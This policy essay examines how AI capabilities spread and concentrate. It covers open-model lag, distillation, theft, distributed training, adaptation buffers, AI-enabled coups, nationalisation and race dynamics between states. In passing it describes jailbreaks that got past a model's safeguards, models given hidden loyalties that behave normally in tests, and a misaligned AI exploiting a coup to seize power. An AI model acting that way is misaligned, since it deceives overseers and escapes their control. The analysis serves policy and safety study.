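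The choice of tests matters more. Raschka's figure and Lee and Barry's might suggest that hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by about 8 to 10 months on private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on an unfamiliar job.

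An average score can also hide how well a model performs the step that causes harm. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier on general rankings in July. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

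All these measurements compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lag is probably longer. Defenders benefit from the extra months only if the laboratory tells them what its private models can do.

### Independent progress

Rival developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers. They also know from the leader's results that a capability is possible, so they are less unsure about where to invest.

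A shortage of chips slows Chinese developers less than one might expect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 in Edwards and Emberson's data, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 11 times as much. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the less than six months between the two releases would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.6. Distillation may account for some of the remaining difference, and so may errors in the estimates, since Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

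Progress can also come from better post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the test of building attacks in the joint British and American assessment, and two months later Z.ai reported more than twice that score for GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough because the testers were different, but a restriction on new pretraining runs would not have prevented this improvement.

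Closed developers may still pull further ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will gain from training continuously on user feedback. The publisher of an open-weight model sees little of that feedback because the model mostly runs on other people's machines.

### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers, and can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts. This gives the weaker model good worked examples that it would otherwise have to discover itself, although providers often hide the stronger model's full reasoning.

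Chinese laboratories reportedly collected 16 million exchanges from Claude. If each yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Distillation on that scale could not replace pretraining, but it would provide a lot of material for post-training, where a much smaller number of good examples can change what a model does.

Kimi K3 set off a dispute about how much distillation matters. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models covertly and on a large scale. Uren reports that Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could account for the model's performance. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI would gain from blaming copying. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought that people overstated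 the effect of distillation and that changes in training methods were making it less important.

The Decoder reads Kimi K3's poor results at building attacks as support for the accusation. A White House memorandum had said in April that distilled models look comparable to the original on selected tests but don't match its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

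Kimi K3's results fit both explanations. Claude refuses many requests for attacks, so a developer copying it would collect few examples, and the resulting model would be weak at writing attacks. A developer that copied nothing and concentrated on ordinary programming would produce a model with the same weakness. Only Moonshot could settle the question, by training the model again without the disputed data.

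GLM-5.3 is some evidence that capabilities can spread without copying. Mythos Preview's restricted release made it hard to distil, yet GLM-5.3, a comparable open model, arrived about five months later. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models in the meantime, though. Anthropic holds that distillation can't let China catch up with the American frontier. On that view, stopping bulk copying would lengthen China's lag but not make it permanent.

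### Theft

Theft can cut the lag to zero for the thief, but not necessarily for anyone else. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, because publishing it would arm the government's enemies and reveal the theft. Insiders without these reasons for secrecy are more likely to release a model publicly. In January 2024 someone posted one of the French company Mistral's models online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

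Stolen methods can matter as much as stolen weights, because they help a rival train new models even after the stolen weights become outdated. In January 2026, for example, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

### Training across scattered computers

A developer who cannot build or rent a large data centre might combine many small ones. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Most projects that train across scattered data centres build on DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023.

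1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for perhaps 500 steps without contacting the others, and ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. Each site sends its change, θᵢ − θ, to the others or to a coordinator.
4. The sites average the changes, use the average to update the shared weights, and begin again.

Suppose a model has 72 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Sending all of them takes about 19 minutes on a one-gigabit connection. If a training step takes ten seconds, exchanging updates after every step would leave the chips idle more than 99% of the time. With 500 steps between exchanges, the chips compute for 83 minutes and sit idle for 19, and compressing the updates reduces the idle time further.

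One of the largest public runs of this kind, Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026. Its contributors trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about a thousand times as much compute. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that scattered runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. At those rates, scattered runs would catch up in about five years, but the early projects were tiny, and finding a thousand times as many chips will be harder than finding the first few hundred.

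Scattered training is therefore a poor way to reach the frontier at present, though it needs to grow only 12-fold to match the compute behind Kimi K2.5. It may also become useful for reinforcement learning sooner than for pretraining, because much of reinforcement learning involves a model attempting problems and having its attempts scored, which separate computers can do without constant contact. In 2025 Prime Intellect used computers in many places to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. If post-training can add as much hacking ability as Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, even a loose network of computers could make an existing open model considerably more dangerous.

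### The falling cost of use

A capability spreads in practice only when people can afford to use it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using AI to reach a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

Falling AI prices could let criminals afford many more cyberattacks. When the makers of an open-source program repair a flaw, they often publish the new code before most users receive it, so an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. If prices kept falling at the average rate, a $1,000 task would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. A gang with $100,000 could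 pay for 100 such attacks now and about 17,000 in two years.

AISI's prices show that the fall can be uneven. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6, four months older, cost $15.17. This difference is close to the 13-fold rate. In another such comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5, five months older, cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

The 13-fold figure measures the cost of using a model, not of training one. It helps people who want to run an existing model, but anyone training a new frontier model still has to pay for an enormous run. The high cost of training limits how many companies can publish a dangerous model, but once one has done so, only the cost of use limits how many people can exploit it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match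 frontier performance within a year or less. People can then run these models without a hosting company.

### Time for defence

If a capability will spread anyway, the useful question is whether people can prepare before it does. In the simplest model, the time to spare is

T = L − D,

where L is the capability lag and D is the time needed to deploy a defence. If T is negative, attackers have the capability before the defence is ready. The durations below are illustrations.

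| Defence | Time to deploy | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3 months | 0 | 3 months to spare | 7 months to spare |
| New screening rules for DNA sellers | 12 months | 9 months late | 6 months late | 2 months late |
| Vaccine programme | 24 months | 21 months late | 18 months late | 14 months late |

If restricting a model delays the spread of its capabilities by six months, software companies have time to repair flaws, but a country does not have time to vaccinate its population. A ten-month delay would not change either outcome. It would help most with defences that take seven to ten months, so a regulator should find out which defences those are before seeking a longer delay.

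The model overstates how useful vaccines are, because nobody can make one for an unknown virus. Work on a vaccine can start only when someone identifies the virus, not when a laboratory first trains an AI model that could design it. Preparations that work against many diseases, such as filtering indoor air and storing masks, can start as soon as that AI model is trained, so they make better use of the lag.

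It is also too optimistic about software. Defenders can't start until they know about the capability, so a delay of s months in telling them leaves only L − s − D months. Even after a repair is available, some machines stay vulnerable for a long time. If half of the remaining machines install it each month, about 16,000 out of a million are still vulnerable after six months. Publishing a repair also lets attackers use it to work out an attack, so defenders then have much less time to install it. Before open models could turn fixes into attacks, a browser company could take a few weeks to send out a fix with fairly little risk. The Firefox experiment suggests that this is no longer safe.

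New capabilities also keep arriving. If each defence takes nine months and the lag is six, attackers have a three-month opening every time. If frontier models gain an important new capability every three months, one opening begins as the last one closes, so the world is never fully protected. Defenders would have to shorten D permanently, for example by making updates automatic, because a single successful emergency programme would not be enough.

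### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, based a policy proposal on this reasoning in an April 2025 essay. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments trying to permanently keep a capability from everyone else will need increasingly intrusive measures as it gets cheaper. She says they should instead expect it to spread and use the buffer to prepare by repairing software, screening DNA orders and getting better at detecting outbreaks.

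Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before criminals had a comparable model. About five months later, criminals had GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never got past Claude's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and considered it highly capable at hacking. The vulnerability count does not show how many fixes had reached users by the time criminals had GLM-5.3.

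In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the five months were so important. He stands by his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He had expected a leak to cause more incidents, sooner, but not a new kind of disaster. He was writing after "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws that strained the teams who respond to attacks, and he admits he is nervous about his prediction. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for instance, worked only if the victim visited the attacker's website.

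Lambert's argument is weaker against adaptation buffers than against warnings of catastrophe. If an early leak would have brought the same attacks forward by five months, the restriction gave overworked repair teams five more months, which is all a buffer is supposed to do. The argument does count against restrictions that are burdensome to enforce, since the harm they postpone may be moderate.

Another objection is that the buffer mostly helps insiders. When Hugging Face, a capable defender, was attacked in July, the closed models refused to help it. A small water company may not hear about a new capability until criminals use it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks that by June it was already too late to confine such abilities to trustworthy users. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia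 and New Zealand) had just urged all organisations to prepare. The two positions are closer than they look, because a public warning is one of the better uses of a buffer.

The most serious objection comes from people who want stronger control. A buffer helps only if a defence exists, and for some capabilities there may be none that anyone could deploy within a few years. Toner's approach would then only postpone the harm, and a long-lasting restriction could be justified despite its drawbacks, even if it were certain to fail eventually. The reply is that a government can lengthen L through better security, limits on bulk copying and controls on chip exports, and shorten D through standing preparations. But nobody has shown how to extend a lag of months to several years, so this reply is much more convincing for hacking than for biology.

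### Encryption in the 1990s

The American export rules that failed to contain PGP also restricted commercial software. Until the mid-1990s, companies could easily sell mass-market encryption abroad only if its keys were 40 bits long, so Netscape made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for most foreigners. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone who could try all the 40-bit keys in an hour would need about seven years to try all the 56-bit keys, and far longer than the age of the universe to try all the 128-bit keys.

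The controls delayed the use of strong encryption more than the knowledge of it. Foreigners could read the mathematics in journals and download programs such as PGP, but most people used whatever came with their software. The delay made it easier for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages for some years, and gave them time to develop other methods, such as breaking into computers to read messages before they were encrypted.

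Several pressures ended the policy. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message encrypted by the 40-bit version of Netscape in eight days using about 120 computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. A university survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the policy was costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone. That May a federal appeals court ruled that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case. The government had relaxed the rules in stages from 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a review.

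The weakened encryption made for export outlasted the policy by many years. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make a large share of secure websites, including American ones, use the old export-strength keys because the servers still supported them. The AI equivalent would be a deliberately weakened model that customers build into their systems and never replace. This is a reason to put an end date on any restricted version.

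The comparison suggests that a restriction works for a while against ordinary users but poorly against determined ones, and that foreign competitors gradually weaken it. But the comparison is misleading in two ways. Encryption mainly protects its users, so the controls left honest people less safe, whereas a model that builds attacks can harm people who never use it. A few programmers could also write strong encryption from published mathematics, while building a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, which should make AI easier to restrict at first.

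Encryption also hardly needed improving once it was strong enough, so a well-designed program from 1999 with 128-bit keys can still keep a secret today. But an AI model from a year ago is well behind the best ones. If defenders have newer models, the old one may be much less dangerous by the time everyone can run it, at least in hacking, because defenders can use the newer models to fix the vulnerabilities it could exploit, though a recipe for a pathogen does not become less dangerous in this way.

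## Would the central part take over the rest?

Leaks and imitation spread AI capabilities, but other pressures concentrate them. Large developers have lower costs per customer than small ones and increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, and governments want control of whatever their security depends on. If these pressures were strong enough, the central part of a mixed arrangement would absorb the rest.

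### Economies of scale

A developer pays for training once, however many customers use the model. Suppose two companies each spend $3 billion on training and $0.50 to process each million tokens. To break even, a company that sells 10^16 tokens has to charge $0.80 per million, while one that sells a tenth as many has to charge $3.50. The larger company can spend its profits on more chips and train a better model, which brings in more customers.

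Revenue is growing fast enough to pay for a lot of chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But being larger has not guaranteed a company the lead. Anthropic was once much smaller than OpenAI, but its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and it is now ahead in Menlo Ventures' count of business spending.

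Extra compute also has diminishing returns. In the scaling laws OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times the compute reduced a model's error in predicting text by only about 11%. Imitators can match last year's abilities for a fraction of the original cost. Economies of scale explain well why so few companies are at the frontier, but they do not imply that only one will survive.

### AI that speeds up AI research

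A developer's best model can write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for its successor. If the successor is better at research, the model after that should arrive sooner. The developer can use unreleased models for this work, so competitors cannot buy the same help.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the most detailed outside assessment of this feedback. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Other analyses of the data gave results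 from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have improved at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration also falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

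Whether the feedback concentrates power depends on how soon rivals get it too. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader doubles its speed. If the follower never speeds up, it will be eight months behind after a year. If it doubles its own speed once its model is as good as the leader's was at that point, it stays four months behind, but the gap in ability doubles because four months now brings as much progress as eight did before.

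Followers seem to be speeding up. AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking ability fell during the period when METR thinks Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. But AISI's estimate leaves out unreleased models, where a growing lead might appear first.

How far the feedback could go depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. In a common model, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times each time the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If r is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months. Nobody knows the value of r for frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating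 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which don't include choosing which research questions to pursue.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought considers a case where this feedback is very strong. Suppose the first project to build AGI can make its systems do what its governing board wants. If those systems quickly improve themselves far beyond human ability, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop rival projects. Other governments would then have only the power the project chose to give back.

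For the central part to take over the rest, progress would have to be fast, last a long time and happen almost entirely inside the project. Forethought thinks such an explosion in ability is fairly likely, but says it holds its views on the implications weakly. Its reasons for doubt are that progress may hit bottlenecks, competitors may soon catch up, and AI may take a long time to change the physical world. An army of robots needs factories, and advanced chips need equipment from several countries. The short lags that researchers measured in 2026 are evidence against an extreme concentration of ability, at least for now.

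The risk of a takeover also depends on the type of project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A national project is harder to restrain, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they got the model weights. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest for outsiders to stop, which raises the risk that it would dominate everyone else. Forethought nevertheless prefers an alliance of democracies, because its members could resist one another if one became authoritarian, which would lower the risk of a dictator within the project.

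### Governments and open models

Governments can want more control over AI even if they do not expect a world government. In 2026 the American government restricted some closed models directly, and American and Chinese officials considered measures against open ones.

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 on a popular web programming ranking within a day of being announced in July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, links the American debate about a ban to the growing use of Chinese open models abroad. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 through distillation, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and American officials threatened sanctions.

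Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which also limits what Moonshot could have taken from it. Eighteen days might be enough to collect examples for the last stage of training, but most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters must have come earlier. Moonshot could also have copied older Claude models.

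Chinese officials were worried about their own technology going abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The options went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models, according to The Wire China. On 17 July President Xi urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The draft export rules of October were milder.

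The United States could ban the use of Chinese open models to keep them out of the country, and China could ban new open releases to keep its models from going abroad. Either ban would shrink the open part of the mixture, but China's would do more damage to distributed control because the best open models are Chinese.

Restrictions also create resistance. According to Lawfare (2026), many countries are developing their own AI partly because they fear that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. An index described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and four do both. More than half of these 40 projects therefore still depend on weights that someone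 else chose to publish. Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt models.

### Nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies. A public project could share information with the armed forces more easily, and elected officials would be responsible for it. Forethought adds that a government will probably intervene anyway if a private company is about to build AGI, so a planned takeover may be better than a hasty one.

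Opponents of nationalisation argue that it would give the best AI to a government that already has soldiers, courts and tax collectors. Employees could no longer take their skills to a competitor, and journalists and auditors would face secrecy laws. Nationalisation might also slow the work, because many researchers would leave and owners would demand compensation.

A government can get much of the benefit of owning an AI company without nationalising it. It can require strong security, pay for it, test models and buy a guaranteed right to use them. It can also buy a share of a company, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. These methods leave other companies free to compete, but they can still add up to control if one official can combine them, as when the Defense Secretary threatened Anthropic with both blacklisting and compulsory supply.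 Nationalisation is most defensible if private companies cannot protect a truly dangerous model from theft even with government help, and least defensible as a way to win an ordinary commercial race.

### AI-enabled coups

A government or company that controls advanced AI could also lose control of it to a few of its own leaders. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers were slow to follow orders, and parliament voted within hours to lift it.

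In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove the protection that comes from a coup needing many human helpers. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials and obeyed one leader whatever the law said, the leader would need far fewer people. Suppose a plot needs 300 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 5%. If AI does the work of 290 of them, that chance rises to about 90%.

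A developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests and in government service but helped one person when the opportunity came. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Exclusive access is a simpler route. The head of a company or agency with a model far ahead of everyone else's could use it to plan a takeover, find flaws in military networks or design weapons.

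Replacing people with AI could instead make coups harder, since a model trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse them in every office and drone that used it. But anyone who could retrain the model could remove that refusal everywhere at once, whereas a plotter has to win over human officers one by one. A coup might also help a misaligned AI take power for itself, because the plotters would have to give it broad authority while removing the people who could have supervised it.

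### Checks on a central controller

Several checks could restrain whoever controls the strongest AI. Some of them work only if capable people and models exist outside the centre.

| Check | How it can fail | Need for a strong distributed sector |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of several parties | They collude, or one of them controls the machines | Low, but the parties must be independent |
| Courts and legislatures | They act too late or lack expertise | Moderate |
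| Independent access to equal models | The outside models lag or contain hidden loyalties | High |
| Expiry dates | Officials keep renewing the power | High |
| Audits | The centre limits what auditors see or publish | Moderate |

Forethought's plan to split encrypted weights among several countries protects a stored model better than a running one. While the model is running, the data centre has to hold usable weights, so the country that controls the data centre could try to seize them. The countries would need to consent to important uses of the model as well as to assembling the weights. Even then, they might readily agree to use the model against a country outside the project.

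Courts can stop a government that obeys them. In April 1952, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he lacked the authority, and he returned the mills. But the Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on them. Two months could be too long if only the executive had a model that was improving quickly. Legislators also need technical advice from people who do not work for the government they are checking.

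Giving courts, legislators and opposition parties access to models as good as the centre's would help them detect a plot and defend themselves. But if the centre grants this access, it can also withdraw it or supply a copy with a hidden loyalty. Independent access requires another developer. A slightly weaker model may be enough to inspect code or check a legal argument, but not to stop an attack by a much stronger one.

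An expiry date shifts the burden to whoever wants the power to continue, because they have to win a new decision. The US government took over the railways in December 1917, Congress soon set a time limit on its control, and the railways returned to their owners in March 1920. Forethought's example is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim rules giving an American company most of the votes. Its members then negotiated permanent rules that reduced American control from 1973. By contrast, a national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president renewed it. An expiry date also works only if someone is able to take the power back. The railway companies still existed in 1920, but after ten years of state-run AI there might be no private developer able to resume frontier training.

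METR's work at Anthropic shows what audits can achieve when the company cooperates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. A secret state project could refuse such an audit, so a law would have to guarantee auditors access. Searching for hidden loyalties would require more access, including to the training data and to records of who changed the model. The auditors would also need somewhere outside the project to learn how to audit.

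### The race between states

Competition between states gives each state a reason to distrust these checks, which may slow it down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose baseline or accelerated development. A country that accelerates gives less attention to risk. One country will build AGI first and receive a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, below 50%, of being first. If either accelerates, both incur a loss c from the added risk of catastrophe.

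The last two columns of this table use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%.

| Choices | One country's expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 each instead of the 6 each would get from joint restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. When c is 3, neither country gains by accelerating while the other holds back, but each still accelerates if it expects the other to. This is a coordination problem, which the countries can solve if each can see what the other is doing.

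Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds. Let p be the chance that nobody builds AGI in a given round, C the interim benefit to each country if both show restraint, and F the interim benefit of accelerating alone. If both countries commit to one strategy for the whole race, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the numbers above and c at 1, C has to exceed F by only 0.11 if p is 90%, but by 1 if p is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer, and news like METR's could weaken it. If countries can detect cheating and respond to each other's past behaviour, the threat of permanent acceleration can also sustain restraint.

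Under this condition, imitation also has an unexpected benefit, because the leaks that weaken restrictions can make winning the race less valuable. If the second country soon gets most of what the first has, A − B is small. Cutting it from 8 to 2 reduces the gain from racing from 2 to 0.5, so restraint becomes stable even when c is only 1.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the model is much simpler than reality. It assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and beliefs, that AGI is certain, and that a second racer adds no danger to the first. If that added danger lowered a country's payoff by more than 2 in this example, the country would do better to hold back even after its rival accelerated. The model also does not cover whether a state should race through one national project or several companies. The fear of losing may push governments towards a merger, but as Davidson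 and Hadshar argued, a merger might not be faster.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to stop one another from winning such a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. A rival might start by spying, then secretly degrade training runs, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. If every state knows this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from trying.

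Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack it can hardly miss, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, without knowing how close it is. AI progress has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, and satellites might not detect a software breakthrough. Critics, including researchers at RAND, also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state for long. Companies can keep copies of model weights in several places, and engineers can rebuild.

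The risk that sabotage starts a war makes the threat less credible. Suppose a state believes its rival has a 20% chance of achieving dominance, that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it, and that the rival's dominance would be as bad as a war. Sabotage then reduces the risk of dominance by 10 percentage points, so it makes sense only if its chance of starting a war is below 10%. Two governments that estimate these numbers differently could easily misread each other.

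Defenders of MAIM reply that states already spy on AI companies, and that even imperfect sabotage can discourage an expensive project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose setting clear rules about escalation, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to let states show they are not seeking dominance. Inspections would make the system safer, but a state that accepted them might not need the threat of sabotage.

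Even if mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) worked between states, it would not protect distributed control within them. Each government would fear sabotage, and so would have a reason to move frontier AI into guarded sites and screen everyone who worked there. The world could then end up with several rival governments, each of which had absorbed its own country's AI companies.

### When neither pressure wins

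A mixture needs a capability lag that is neither too short nor too long. If a dangerous capability spreads before people can deploy a defence, the restriction has failed. If the leader stays ahead long enough to gain power that nobody can reverse, the centre can absorb the rest. Let D again be the time needed for a defence, and W the time a leader needs to make its power permanent. A lag L avoids both dangers when

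D < L < W.

If research feedback cut W to one year, a six-month lag would still leave time for the software repair in the earlier example, but the two-year vaccine programme would take too long even with no lag.

But the lag for one dangerous capability can differ from the lag for AI in general. Several governments could try to restrict the ability to design pathogens for years while general models spread within months. Developers would then have to remove dangerous biological knowledge from open models so that users could not easily restore it, and nobody has shown that such removal can last. Governments could also raise W by encouraging competing developers and several sources of chips, and by limiting how quickly one body can deploy AI in government and the armed forces.

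The open part also depends on developers continuing to release open models. A few Chinese companies now provide most of the strongest ones, so a change in Chinese government policy could remove much of the supply even if AI technology did not favour concentration. Public funding for open models in several countries would make the supply less fragile, but the funded developers would need enough compute to train their own models instead of adapting published ones.
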